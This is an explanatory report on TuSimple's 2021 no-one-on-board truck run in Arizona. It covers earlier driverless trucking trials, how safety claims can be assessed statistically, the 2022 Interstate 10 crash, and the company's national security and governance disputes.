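# TuSimple's driverless truck run from Tucson to Phoenix, December 2021

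## Driverless trucks before December 2021: trials and forecasts

TuSimple developed self-driving systems for heavy trucks and had offices in San Diego and Beijing. On the night of 22 December 2021, one of its trucks drove more than 80 miles on public roads in Arizona, from Tucson to the Phoenix area, with nobody on board. The company called the trip a world first. Other developers had already run trucks on highways under software control, two of them with an empty cab, and executives and AI researchers had predicted when later milestones would come. People used "driverless" for all these trials and predictions, though the arrangements differed a good deal.

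### The basic terms

The vehicles here are Class 8 trucks, the heaviest US class. This class covers trucks with a gross vehicle weight (the most a vehicle may weigh with its load) above 33,000 pounds, including the tractors that pull semi-trailers. An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that does all the driving within set conditions. The sensors are usually cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

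The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 4, the system drives and handles its own failures within set conditions, without needing a human as backup. Insurance Journal (2021), citing the US road safety regulator, explained that a human "need not pay attention in those circumstances". The company chooses the conditions, which are the roads, weather, hours and speeds for which it designs the system. Engineers call them the operational design domain, and this report calls them operating conditions. A truck that can drive only on one dry interstate at night and a truck that can drive on every road in Texas in a storm may both be Level 4.

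A safety driver is a person in the cab who watches the automated driving system and can take over. Remote driving means steering or braking the vehicle from a distance, and does not include only monitoring it or giving it advice. A company can therefore run a truck with no one in the cab and still have a person drive it remotely for part of the trip.

### Why developers started with highway freight

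An interstate has no crossing traffic, no traffic lights and very few pedestrians, and one stretch looks much like the next. In describing the startup Starsky Robotics' plan, SlashGear called the highway "a relatively controlled environment". Unlike a city taxi, which goes wherever the passenger asks, a truck may shuttle between the same two depots for years. A developer can therefore map one road closely and drive it hundreds of times before running a truck with nobody in the cab.

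Labor costs were another reason to automate trucks. Starsky's founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, told the trade magazine HDT that the main problem in North American logistics was getting anyone to spend a month at a time in a truck. Annual driver turnover at large fleets averaged 89 percent in 2018, according to an industry figure in FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics tests first unmanned autonomous truck on public highway in Florida*. The law also limits drivers' working hours, whereas software can run without rest. Shippers hoped for fuel savings too. A logistics director at the brewer Anheuser-Busch estimated in 2016 that automating its hired long-haul trucks would cut fuel surcharges by $50 million a year, though he was promoting a trial at the time and may have been optimistic.

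Highways are harder in other ways, and the first is plain physics. A vehicle at speed *v* that brakes after a delay *t* with deceleration *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

to stop. The second term grows with the square of speed. At the same deceleration, a truck at 65 mph needs nearly seven times the braking distance of one at 25 mph, and a loaded semi cannot brake as hard as a car. At 65 mph it covers about 95 feet every second. The sensors therefore have to pick out a stalled car or a strip of tire from very far off. TuSimple advertised a detection range of 1,000 meters, which is about 34 seconds of travel at that speed.

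The other difficulty is finding a safe place to stop. A city car with a failing sensor can often pull up at the curb, but a truck that stops in a highway lane becomes a hazard, and the shoulder may be narrow or missing. A Level 4 truck has no human to call on, so it has to handle the failure itself while still moving at highway speed.

### Three earlier trials

Former Google engineers founded Otto in January 2016, and Uber bought it that August. In the early hours of 20 October 2016, an Otto truck hauled 51,744 cans of Budweiser from Fort Collins to Colorado Springs, Colorado. Anheuser-Busch (2016) called it the world's first commercial shipment by self-driving truck and gave the distance as more than 120 miles. Reported distances vary because the system drove only part of the route. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Truck Delivers* put the whole delivery at 133 miles, including 120 that the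 system drove on Interstate 25.

A professional driver took the truck onto the highway, switched the system on and went to the sleeper berth behind the seats. He stayed there for about two hours and took the wheel again before the exit. Business Insider's *Uber's self-driving truck went on a 120-mile beer run to make history* mentioned a group of transportation officials riding along. None of the accounts describes any remote driving. The truck had an escort, and the chief of the Colorado State Patrol told Transport Topics that his officers treated the run as a special event and kept vehicles around the truck at a safe distance. According to AutoTrader.ca's *Otto and Budweiser Make First Self-Driving Beer Delivery* (2016), Otto had also mapped the road carefully and chosen an hour with little traffic.

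A driver in the sleeper berth cannot grab the wheel in the second or two that an emergency allows, so Otto relied on its software for those 120 miles. The police cars made this much safer by watching the nearby traffic. Otto also envisioned a product that kept the driver on board, to rest on the long stretches and handle the ramps and city streets.

On 16 June 2019, Starsky's Volvo tractor, pulling an unloaded trailer, drove 9.4 miles on Florida's Turnpike with nobody inside. CCJ's *Starsky makes truck history with record unmanned run* (2019) describes the run. A remote driver in Jacksonville, about 200 miles away, started the truck at a rest area and steered it toward the highway. At 30 mph the onboard system took over, using lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. One spotter vehicle drove ahead and another behind. Once the traffic alongside had passed, the remote driver ordered a lane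 change. He then only monitored the truck for about nine miles at 55 mph, before slowing it, taking it off the highway and parking it. Starsky told FreightWaves that he handled about 0.2 miles of the trip. The weather was close to perfect and traffic was light, and the test team had spent two months driving the same route with a safety driver on board.

VentureBeat reported that the remote driver watched six live camera feeds and a count of lost data packets, and steered with something like a video game wheel. At 55 mph a truck covers about 81 feet a second, so it would travel about 40 feet during a half-second lag in the connection. This is presumably one reason Starsky had remote drivers steer only on the slow parts at either end of a trip.

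The Trucker left the question of whether Starsky's run was driverless to the "Word Police". Nobody was in the truck, and in that respect Starsky was ahead of Otto. But a human decided when to change lanes and brought the truck on and off the highway, and carmakers sell lane keeping and adaptive cruise control as aids for an alert driver. By the definition of Level 4, the run looks more modest than the empty cab suggests. Starsky shut down in March 2020 after failing to raise more money.

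Plus, a California company that also worked in China, claimed to have removed the remote driver as well. In late June 2021 its truck drove 20 miles on the newly built Wufengshan highway in Jiangsu province, near Shanghai. Plus (2021) said the truck ran at Level 4 under a special permit, without a safety driver, remote operator or any other human intervention. Neither Plus nor the trade press mentioned an escort.

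The published accounts do not make clear how public the road was that day. Plus described "typical highway traffic". FreightWaves' *Plus completes 20-mile driverless demo on public road in China* called the road a closed course in its subheading, but the article reported that other drivers knew a driverless truck would be among them and were supposed to behave normally. Perhaps the highway was open only to motorists who had been told about the truck. The company's chief executive, David Liu, also spoke of tests involving road debris, crashes blocking the road and highway interchanges, but did not say clearly how much of that happened on the 20-mile drive. The public evidence was Plus's own video of a steering wheel turning in an empty cab, with some aerial shots. Of the three trials, this one was the closest to what TuSimple would attempt six months later.

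### TuSimple's plan and the companies' targets

Mo Chen and Xiaodi Hou founded TuSimple in September 2015, with early funding from Charles Chao of the Chinese media company Sina. The company hauled paid freight from early on, with people on board its trucks. *A little-known trucking startup just beat Tesla and Waymo* (Business Insider, 2019) reported that more than 50 TuSimple trucks were working paid routes in Arizona. The parcel carrier UPS bought a minority stake in August 2019, and by March 2020 TuSimple was expanding its work for UPS to 20 trips a week, from Phoenix to Tucson and to El Paso.

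In July 2020 TuSimple announced the Autonomous Freight Network, which consisted of its trucks, digitally mapped routes, freight terminals at the ends of those routes, and a system for tracking every truck in real time. UPS, the carrier U.S. Xpress, Penske Truck Leasing and the grocery distributor McLane joined as partners, and TuSimple aimed to make the network national. The design suits Level 4 automation because a company that controls the terminals and maps the roads between them can keep its operating conditions narrow and grow one route at a time. Investors liked the plan, and TuSimple's stock market listing in April 2021 raised more than $1 billion and valued the company at almost $8.5 billion.

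TuSimple had set targets for both a demonstration and a product. FreightWaves reported that by August 2021 the company was planning a "driver-out" pilot (its term for running with no human in the vehicle) in Arizona in the fourth quarter of that year. In July 2020, TuSimple and the truck maker Navistar had announced that they would build self-driving trucks at the factory instead of adding the equipment afterwards. Accounts of the date differ, with some giving 2024 for the start of production and others 2025 for commercial sales.

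Other developers' forecasts were also mostly about products, and the dates they gave were too early. Around the time of the Uber deal in August 2016, Otto's co-founder Lior Ron expected fleets of self-driving trucks on the road by early 2017. He may not have meant trucks with empty cabs, since Otto planned to keep a driver on board. The beer delivery announcement two months later was vaguer, referring to opportunities "that can be fully unlocked in the next few years". Starsky, which had three automated trucks in mid-2019, planned to have 25 driverless ones by 2020.

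Plus was the most careful to distinguish a trial from a product. Liu told FreightWaves there was "a huge difference between a limited run demo versus a commercial product". Plus's demonstration in China had covered 20 miles, and the company wanted about 8 billion miles of real driving with safety drivers, plus ten times as many in simulation, before selling a driverless truck. Liu said large-scale use required software, hardware and regulation, and he forecast in Transport Topics' *Driverless Semi Reaches Milestone in Test, Plus Says* (2021) that "all of these will be ready around 2024". Plus also expected to begin a driverless pilot in 2022 in what it called a dedicated environment, which sounds more like a port or a private road than an interstate.

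### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016, a few months before the beer delivery, and 352 people replied, or 21 percent. The abstract lists activities in which the respondents expected AI to outperform humans, including "driving a truck (by 2027)", a much harder target than the beer delivery.

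That phrase is shorthand for a question about a whole occupation. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* defines a job as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the forecast could come true without any company deploying the technology. But the trucks would have to operate without a remote driver of the kind Starsky used, do the job better and more cheaply than people rather than just arrive safely, and handle city streets and loading docks as well as the interstate, so one trip on one mapped road could not settle the question, however well it went.

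The year 2027 is when the average forecast reached a 50 percent chance. Each respondent gave three points, such as the number of years until a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the raw answers. The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance within 5 years, or by 2021, a 50 percent chance within 10 years and a 90 percent chance within 20. Another group estimated the probabilities for fixed numbers of years. Their median was also 50 percent at 10 years, but only 75 percent at 20.

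Respondents agreed more closely about truck driving than about the other jobs in the survey. Those who had studied in Asia put an even chance of automation 10.2 years away, and those who had studied in North America put it 10.6 years away. The two groups' estimates for surgeons differed by almost ten years.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and asked about truck driving again using the 2016 definition. Many forecasts had moved earlier since the 2022 survey, and the one for automating the job of AI researcher moved by about 22 years on their statistical test. The truck driver forecast moved by only 0.14 years, well within statistical noise. Both surveys took place after December 2021, so comparing them cannot show whether the Arizona run changed anyone's forecast.

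## The run from Tucson to Phoenix and what it showed

The truck was a Navistar International LT that TuSimple had retrofitted with its own sensors and computers. On the night of 22 December 2021, it left a Union Pacific rail yard in Tucson with nobody in the cab and followed surface streets with traffic signals to Interstate 10. On the interstate, it changed lanes in open traffic and passed vehicles stopped on the shoulder, then exited and drove to a large distribution center in the Phoenix area. TuSimple (2021) announced the trip a week later and said it covered more than 80 miles in one hour and 20 minutes. That averages about 60 mph, including the surface streets, so the truck cannot have driven slowly or stopped for long.

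TuSimple also released an uncut video of the whole drive, and Land Line's *TuSimple completes first 100% driverless truck run on public roads* reports that no one is ever seen inside the truck. The trailer probably carried no customer's goods, although some reports called the trip a freight run. Heavy Duty Trucking's *TuSimple Automates Nation's First Trucking Lane in Arizona* (2022) named Union Pacific as the first customer that would move freight on the driverless route, starting the following spring.

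### How the truck drove itself

The automated driving system worked in stages, which TuSimple (2021) described in a safety framework dated 9 December. The software first located the truck on a stored high-definition map. It then identified vehicles and other objects from camera, lidar and radar data, predicted where they would go, chose a path and a speed, and turned these into steering, throttle and brake commands. In an interview with Heavy Duty Trucking (HDT), TuSimple's chief legal officer, Jim Mullen, credited the system's long range mainly to the cameras.

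Software cannot recognize every object that falls off a pickup. Mullen mentioned furniture on the road and, in one recent case, a kiddie pool. For objects the software could not identify, TuSimple used long-range lidar as what it called a "virtual shield", which stopped the truck if anything lay in its path. The company also programmed the truck to change lanes or speed to keep away from drivers who wandered across lane lines, and to brake before any collision it could not avoid to reduce the speed of impact.

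Because nobody was there to take the wheel, TuSimple had to duplicate the brakes, steering, positioning sensors and power supply. If one of a pair failed, the truck could still drive normally on the other. But TuSimple's rules required it to make a fail-safe stop instead of continuing to its destination, because a second failure might leave it with no control. Engineers call this reaching a minimal risk condition.

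It is less clear where the truck would have stopped. Xiaodi Hou, by then chief executive, said on TuSimple's earnings call in May 2022 that the system had improved during the first quarter and could now pull over to the side of the road "in certain scenarios". So in December 2021, a fail-safe stop may well have meant stopping in a lane of Interstate 10. The safety framework also suggests this, since it lists closing the road after such a stop among the emergency teams' possible tasks.

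TuSimple spent 18 months preparing. According to SiliconANGLE's *TuSimple successfully tests autonomous truck on public roads without driver onboard* (2021), it made 1,800 test runs totaling 150,000 miles on the same stretch. The average was about 83 miles a run, so these were presumably complete trips. Engineers deliberately caused faults to check that the backups took over quickly and kept the truck stable, and a separate team looked for ways to break the system. In the last rehearsals, TuSimple drove the route with the full escort and a safety driver at the wheel. It designed the system so that the software build would stay the same for the driver-out run.

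Before taking the driver out, TuSimple wanted to cover a target number of miles without an unplanned disengagement, in which the safety driver takes over or the system gives up control. It extrapolated the target from its road data. The framework gives neither the target nor the number of such miles the company had driven, and outsiders would have learned more from either figure than from the video. A committee of TuSimple executives, including the chief executive, was responsible for making sure the company followed the framework before the launch. TuSimple did not seek certification to industry standards, which it said assume a human driver.

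### The escort and "no human intervention"

A survey vehicle drove at least five miles ahead of the truck, which at 65 mph is a little under five minutes. Its crew could spot stationary hazards, such as a closed lane, a new construction zone, a crash or debris, but not a car cutting in front of the truck or a ladder that fell onto the road after they had passed. Cheng Lu, TuSimple's chief executive at the time of the run, said on the company's February 2022 earnings call that the survey vehicle did not communicate with the truck at all. That seems to be true only of direct communication, because the safety framework allowed the survey crew to ask the crew of the chase vehicle behind the truck to order a stop.

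The chase vehicle's crew could put the truck into a fail-safe stop but, according to Lu, could not control it in any other way, such as by steering or choosing a lane. They could catch faults visible from outside that the truck's own checks might miss, such as a slow drift across the lane or a smoking brake, but they would have reacted too late in an emergency lasting a second or two. Reports differ on how far back the chase vehicle was. TuSimple gave a distance of half a mile for the police, while Transport Topics' *TuSimple Logs First No-Human Road Test* gave it for the chase vehicle. Half a mile takes about 28 seconds to drive at 65 mph.

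The police cars were mostly unmarked, and Lu said they occasionally left and rejoined the highway to avoid affecting traffic. During Otto's beer delivery, by contrast, officers kept other vehicles away from the truck. The police following TuSimple's truck were half a mile behind and could not have prevented a collision. They would have been useful if the truck had stopped, because they could have warned approaching traffic about a dark semi on or beside the interstate.

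Arizona's role was mostly procedural. The state required TuSimple to file a detailed plan with its departments of transportation and public safety and to certify that the truck met federal requirements, This Is Tucson reported. Transport Topics described the transportation department's role as "approval and supervision". Neither account mentions the state testing the software. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving safety for 25 years, said in WBUR's *Take a ride in a robot semi-truck* (2022) that no regulations covered software safety. He said "the companies are deciding when they're ready".

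"No human intervention" means that nobody steered, braked or ordered a stop during those 80 minutes. People still scouted the road, watched the truck from behind and could have ended the trip at any time. TuSimple's rules treated a truck that kept driving without its escort crew as out of control. The rule mattered on a later run, when equipment in the chase vehicle failed and the truck made a fail-safe stop although, by Lu's account, nothing was wrong with the truck.

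### The claim to be first

TuSimple claimed that its truck was the first Class 8 truck to drive on open public roads with no human in the vehicle and no human intervention, and it specified that this ruled out remote control. The claim to be first depends on nearly all of these qualifiers.

Otto's truck had a driver in the sleeper berth. Starsky's had no one on board, but a remote driver steered it at both ends of the trip. The term "Class 8" excludes Gatik, which was already running smaller box trucks for Walmart without a safety driver on a seven-mile stretch in Arkansas (Euronews, 2022). It doesn't exclude any of the earlier trials of heavy trucks.

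Plus also reported an empty cab and no remote operator, so TuSimple's claim to be first on open roads depends on whether Plus's highway was open to the public. Coverage in 2021 was inconsistent on that point. Two years later, FreightWaves' *TuSimple completes 39-mile driverless run in China traffic* described the highway as "not open to the public". That supports TuSimple, but FreightWaves had contradicted itself in 2021, and the later description may not be new evidence. On the day of the announcement, FreightWaves' *TuSimple claims success on 80-mile driverless Class 8 pilot in Arizona* called TuSimple's run only the first in the United States, which is a safer claim. TuSimple's route was also four times as long as Plus's and included city streets and traffic signals.

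### What clean miles can show about safety

Lu told WBUR that the run was significant "because it demonstrates that we're safe". Some simple statistics show how far 80 miles can support that. Suppose that failures, meaning events in which a human would have had to step in, happen at random at an average rate of *λ* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is

*P* = *e*^(−*λn*)

The 95 percent upper bound is the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty. Setting *P* to 0.05 gives *λ* = ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. For 80 miles, that is one failure every 27 miles. A truck that needed rescuing every 27 miles on average would still get from Tucson to Phoenix without a failure one time in twenty, so one clean trip cannot rule out that TuSimple's truck was that unreliable.

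By early February 2022 TuSimple had completed seven driver-out runs totaling about 550 miles. If no failures occurred in those miles, the bound improves to one failure every 183 miles. Whether any did depends on how one counts the fail-safe stop. Lu said that six "perfect" runs followed it, which with the first run makes seven, so the interrupted trip was apparently an eighth. The truck did what its designers intended, and TuSimple regarded the stop as further evidence for its safety case. Someone judging the whole operation, including the chase vehicle, would count the stop as a failure. With one failure the bound is about 4.74/*n*, or one failure every 116 miles.

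Both figures show how little the driver-out miles prove on their own. The truck's real failure rate was probably much lower than either figure, given the 1,800 test runs. The missing rehearsal figures would have helped a good deal. If TuSimple had driven 10,000 miles in a row on this route without a disengagement, the upper bound would have been one failure every 3,300 miles.

Koopman told WBUR that a fatal crash happens about once every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that its driverless trucks do no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or 3.75 million trips from Tucson to Phoenix. Koopman's figure covers all vehicles, not just heavy trucks. Even if heavy trucks had three times as many fatal crashes per mile, the company would still need about 100 million miles.

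Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation had made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that demonstrating safety would require 275 million failure-free miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test driving alone and need other methods.

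TuSimple also had a much longer record of 5.4 million miles driven under software control without an at-fault accident, according to FreightWaves' *‘That guy was nuts!’*. By the 3/*n* rule, that implies at most one such accident every 1.8 million miles. But those trucks had safety drivers, so the figure describes the software and the driver together. In one incident from the same article, a TuSimple truck was turning right into the company's driveway when an SUV sped past on its right, partly in the bike lane, and the safety driver braked hard. He thought the truck would have stopped by itself, but he didn't wait to find out. Because the record includes interventions like this, it cannot simply be applied to trucks with no one in the cab.

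### An engineering test or a show for investors

Lu argued that taking the driver out forces a company to finish the system, because a developer can postpone a hard case for years if a human is there to handle it. During the 550 driver-out miles, the trucks met 36 vehicles on the shoulder, about one every 15 miles, and the software had to deal with every one. Lu concluded that the system was "feature complete", meaning that it had every capability a commercial route requires. TuSimple also repeated the trip, sometimes twice in one night and sometimes in early evening traffic, as a company would if it wanted to find out whether the operation worked.

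Koopman told WBUR that removing the backup driver made no sense as safety testing. His objection is hard to answer, because a run with a safety driver who never touches the wheel yields the same data about the software, and the driver can take over if it fails. An empty cab does test whether the company can start, monitor and recover a truck with no one in it, but TuSimple had rehearsed those steps with a driver on board. Koopman also called TuSimple one of the most transparent companies in the industry and said it followed safety standards that others did not. His complaint was about incentives, since the first company to reach the market stood to make billions of dollars.

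TuSimple's investors had been waiting for the run. On the company's first earnings call after its stock market listing, analysts kept returning to the driver-out plan, and FreightWaves' *Wall Street watching as TuSimple focuses on autonomous trucking’s holy grail* called them "fixated" on it. TuSimple had promised the run for the last quarter of 2021 and completed it nine days before the quarter ended. On a call in February, Lu told analysts that the run showed TuSimple's "track record of hitting milestones on time", but later in the call he said the company had not done it to hit a timeline.

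The company's descriptions of the run were inconsistent too. In November 2021, Lu said the pilot was "not meant to be a demo or PR stunt". A month later, TuSimple's safety framework used the phrase "driver-out demo". When the news came out, Lu told FreightWaves he expected it to "translate to our share price". A Morgan Stanley analyst called the test "an unqualified success", but the shares fell 9 percent that day.

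The run could have been both a first step and a demonstration. Nothing in the record suggests that TuSimple faked the driving, and a pure stunt would not have needed six more trips. But the company seems to have chosen the deadline and the publicity with shareholders in mind. A better way to tell a first step from a demonstration is to see whether TuSimple later removed the escort and carried freight.

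### The driverless runs that followed

In February 2022, TuSimple said the pilot would continue permanently, after first describing it as lasting a month or two. "What we're doing is not a one-time event," the chief financial officer, Pat Dillon, said in FreightWaves' *TuSimple will haul ‘driver out’ intermodal freight loads for Union Pacific*. The company planned to haul Union Pacific's freight in the spring, and to add daytime runs and drop the survey vehicle within the year.

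Hou told analysts that TuSimple had completed "over 10" driver-out missions by 3 May. On some drives, staff had triggered fail-safe stops on Interstate 10 to test the trucks' new ability to pull over. The Union Pacific run had slipped to the third quarter because TuSimple had decided to haul a container, which is what the railroad mostly moves, instead of an ordinary trailer. On 6 April, one of TuSimple's trucks had crashed with two people on board, and the company had temporarily grounded its fleet.

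TuSimple had still not made the Union Pacific run by its next earnings call, on 2 August. Hou blamed a road closure outside the distribution center. A JPMorgan analyst referred to the first wave of driver-out runs as done, and Hou did not correct him. The last of those runs therefore probably took place in the spring or early summer of 2022, and the total was more than ten trips, or roughly 800 miles. Hou also said that the support vehicles would stay for the rest of the year, because removing them depended on more reliable hardware that TuSimple was still building.

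In June 2023, FreightWaves reported that TuSimple planned a commercial driverless run on the same part of Interstate 10 for 2024. By December 2023, the company had stopped its pilots, according to Supply Chain Digest (2023).

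## The crash, the national security dispute and the exit from the United States

The April 2021 stock market listing brought TuSimple more than $1 billion and left its founders, Xiaodi Hou and Mo Chen, with a majority of the votes. Each owned 12 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes apiece. An affiliate of Sina, TuSimple's early backer, owned more than 5 percent of the company. Fioravanti (2025), the Delaware judge in a later dispute between the founders, set out these facts in *Post-Trial Memorandum Opinion*. He also noted that TuSimple had disclosed to prospective investors, in its listing documents, a request from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that reviews foreign investments for security risks. On 1 March 2021, CFIUS had asked the company for a formal filing on Sina's holdings.

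### The crash on Interstate 10

On 6 April 2022, a TuSimple truck was driving on Interstate 10 in Tucson at 65 mph with a safety driver and a test engineer on board. The automated driving system had disengaged a few minutes earlier, while a command to turn left was pending. The crew tried to switch the system back on without properly rebooting it, and the control unit carried out the old command. According to an internal company report cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), the command was two and a half minutes old, enough time for a truck at 65 mph to travel about 2.7 miles.

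The truck swerved across the next lane and the shoulder. The safety driver took the wheel and steered back, but the truck's left front corner hit the concrete barrier. The impact scuffed a tire and damaged a radar unit, but nobody was hurt. Phil Koopman, who had criticized the driver-out runs, discussed the crash video in a post on his blog Safe Autonomy, *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022). He pointed out that the truck would have hit a white pickup in an adjacent lane if the pickup had been in a slightly different position.

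TuSimple blamed the crew, telling the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that the crash was "a failed attempt to engage the system as a result of human error". It also argued that it did not have to report the crash, because the Level 4 system had not been operating in the 30 seconds before the truck touched the barrier. That may be correct under the reporting rule. But TuSimple acknowledged in the same filing that the control unit turned the steering, so the crew's mistake explains only the first step of the accident.

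Researchers at Carnegie Mellon told The Wall Street Journal that common safeguards would have prevented the rest. They said a safety driver should not be able to engage a system that isn't working properly. The truck should ignore any command more than a couple of hundredths of a second old, the time it takes to travel about two feet at 65 mph. And the software should never allow such a sharp turn at that speed. After the crash, TuSimple changed the system to engage only when fully functional. A former TuSimple engineer called the change long overdue, and Koopman called it a "technical band-aid" for one particular failure. He asked why the crew had no two-person checklist or, if they had one, why they had not followed it. People doing repetitive tests will sometimes skip a step, and a safe design has to allow for that.

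The same sequence was unlikely on a driver-out run, because nobody would be in the cab to switch the system back on at highway speed. But the missing check on old commands is more worrying in an empty truck, because no one could steer it back.

More than a dozen former employees told the newspaper that TuSimple was taking risks on public roads in its rush to market. Some people familiar with the matter said that turning the steering wheel did not always shut off the automated system, and that managers had dismissed safety drivers' complaints about this. Koopman wondered whether the fault had contributed to the crash, but nobody has established that it did. Other sources said TuSimple had set a goal of 500 practice runs before the Tucson to Phoenix trip and had completed fewer than half. TuSimple had publicly claimed 1,800 test runs on that stretch. Both figures could be right if the 500 were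 meant to be full rehearsals. The company said it had gone ahead "after addressing any and all legitimate concerns".

Most of these accusers were anonymous, and former employees may have grievances. John Lindland, once TuSimple's top safety official, made his accusation under his own name in a lawsuit filed in March 2021, before the crash. He said the company had fired him for refusing to sign off on safety standards that it had not met. TuSimple denied the accusation.

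TuSimple grounded its fleet after the crash and ordered what it called an independent review. In a blog post quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), the company said this was the first road incident it had been responsible for in 7.2 million miles of testing. Given one incident in that distance, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is one every 1.5 million miles with safety drivers on board. The company called its record "many times better" than that of ordinary trucks and cited more than 500,000 large-truck crashes a year. But it gave no mileage for those trucks, so the crash count doesn't show whether TuSimple's were safer.

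The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, opened a compliance investigation in May 2022, and NHTSA staff joined it. In March 2023, TuSimple announced that FMCSA had closed the investigation without penalties. Elkins reported for Investing.com that, according to the company, NHTSA had declined to open a separate one. The Truckers Report relayed TuSimple's statement that FMCSA had "cleared" it. That is a generous reading because, as Koopman had pointed out, no regulation covered the safety of the software, so FMCSA may have had little to penalize even if it had concerns about the design.

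### The national security agreement and Hydron

By the time of the crash, TuSimple was also under government supervision, having signed a national security agreement with CFIUS on 18 February 2022. According to The China Project's *Self-driving trucks with Chinese ties face a long road ahead* (2023), the agreement committed TuSimple to limiting outside access to some of its data and technology. The agreement also barred Sina from increasing its stake or nominating replacement directors, and required TuSimple to appoint a security director and set up a government security committee on its board.

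Accounts of CFIUS's view of the risk differ. The China Project reported that CFIUS saw no security threat in Sina's 2017 investment. The *Consolidated Financial Statements* of CreateAI, as TuSimple has been called since December 2024, describe the agreement as a way to resolve risks that CFIUS had identified. Perhaps CFIUS was satisfied only once the agreement was in place.

Cheng Lu resigned as chief executive on 3 March, and Hou replaced him and became chairman. Sina's two representatives on the board, Charles Chao and Bonnie Zhang, did not stand for reelection that spring, and neither did Chen. That left Hou and four independent directors.

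Chen had also founded Hydron, which made hydrogen-fueled trucks in China with backing from Sina, and he held a majority stake in it. TuSimple's managers had reason to see Hydron as a competitor as well as a possible customer. Bloomberg Law's *Saga of Chinese Trucking Firm Exposes US National Security Gaps* (2025) describes a dinner in San Diego in June 2022 at which Chao played the managers a marketing video of an autonomous Hydron truck in the desert.

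That same month, the audit committee of TuSimple's board began investigating the company's dealings with Hydron, with help from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. It found that TuSimple employees might have spent paid hours on Hydron's business in 2021. TuSimple valued the work at less than $300,000 but more than $120,000, enough to count as a related-party transaction (a deal with a business in which an insider has an interest). The sum was tiny for a company of TuSimple's size, and the more important question was whether the employees had also given Hydron technology that the security agreement restricted.

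### The founders remove the board

On 30 October 2022, the independent directors told Hou to resign that day or lose his job the next. He did not resign, and on 31 October the board fired him as chief executive and chief technology officer and removed him as chairman. He remained a director. A week later, TuSimple said the directors were concerned about his "lack of candor and transparency with the Board" and connected the decision to the Hydron investigation.

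Fioravanti later examined text messages from those weeks and found that Chao, Zhang and another Sina executive, Yunli Liu, had remained closely involved in TuSimple's governance despite the security agreement, and that Chen was coordinating with them. They persuaded Hou not to resign and to help them remove the other directors. On 9 November, at his home in San Diego, Hou signed the documents, including a voting agreement that gave Chen control of Hou's votes. The night before, Hou had texted Lu that he was taking a "personal risk" and that any arrest would last only a couple of days.

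The next day, Hou and Chen used their votes to remove all four independent directors, including the security director. That left the government security committee with no members, and TuSimple no longer met the stock exchange's rules on board independence. Lu returned as chief executive and Chen became executive chairman. Jim Mullen, TuSimple's former chief legal officer, wrote to Lu, "So now Founder in Beijing who founded Hydron has full controlling shares."

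After a trial, the judge found that these events had happened, but the case was about the voting agreement, so he did not have to decide whether any technology had gone to China.

The US Treasury and Defense Departments, which monitored the security agreement for CFIUS, opened two investigations. One, into the removal of the directors, led to a penalty notice alleging that TuSimple had violated the agreement. The other examined whether the company had passed restricted intellectual property to third parties, and according to CreateAI it never led to a penalty notice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began investigating TuSimple's relationship with Hydron in December 2022. CreateAI had no outcome to report by March 2026.

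Press reports went further than the government's formal allegations. On the day of Hou's firing, The Wall Street Journal reported that federal authorities were investigating whether TuSimple had improperly financed Hydron and transferred technology to it. The newspaper later reported that at least one member of CFIUS had urged an espionage investigation of the founders and the chief executive. TuSimple denied that report, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple denies report of push for espionage investigation*.

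### The Foton report

In May 2025 the Journal published a more detailed story, based on hundreds of pages of company correspondence. It reported that TuSimple had sent a large amount of data to Foton, a Chinese truck manufacturer, about a week after signing the security agreement. *TuSimple sent sensitive self-driving data to China* (Bellan, 2025) described the material as "effectively the blueprint of an American-made autonomous vehicle system". Foton had asked for data from TuSimple's test drives in Texas. In February 2022 a US-based employee wrote to a colleague, "They want a lot of details," according to OODA Loop's *The Self-Driving Truck Startup That Siphoned Trade Secrets to Chinese Companies*.

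Bellan could not reach CreateAI for comment. CreateAI's accounts for 2025 do not name Foton but state that the company settled the intellectual property investigation without admitting a violation.

The correspondence is better evidence than the earlier anonymous accounts because employees wrote the messages at the time and had no obvious reason to invent the requests. It suggests that TuSimple probably shared valuable technical data with a Chinese partner. This broke the agreement only if the Foton data fell into one of the categories of intellectual property that the agreement restricted. The government investigated transfers to third parties but settled without bringing a charge, so it remains unclear whether TuSimple broke the agreement.

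The day after Bellan's article appeared, Senator Josh Hawley asked the Justice Department to investigate. One question in his letter, *Hawley Letter to AG Bondi on Export Violations* (Hawley, 2025), was whether TuSimple had provided protected information to Hydron, Foton or the Chinese vehicle maker BAIC. The Justice Department had not charged anyone when Hawley wrote the letter.

### Why TuSimple left

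TuSimple lost money throughout these disputes, and its accumulated losses had reached $1.61 billion by the end of 2022. That December, the board approved a plan to cut a quarter of the staff, or about 350 people if the company still had the roughly 1,400 employees it had reported in the summer. Until then, TuSimple had made most of its cost cuts in the US business because it was considering selling the Chinese one. In 2023 the company had revenue of $307,000, less than a hundredth of what it earned in interest, and a net loss of $280.5 million.

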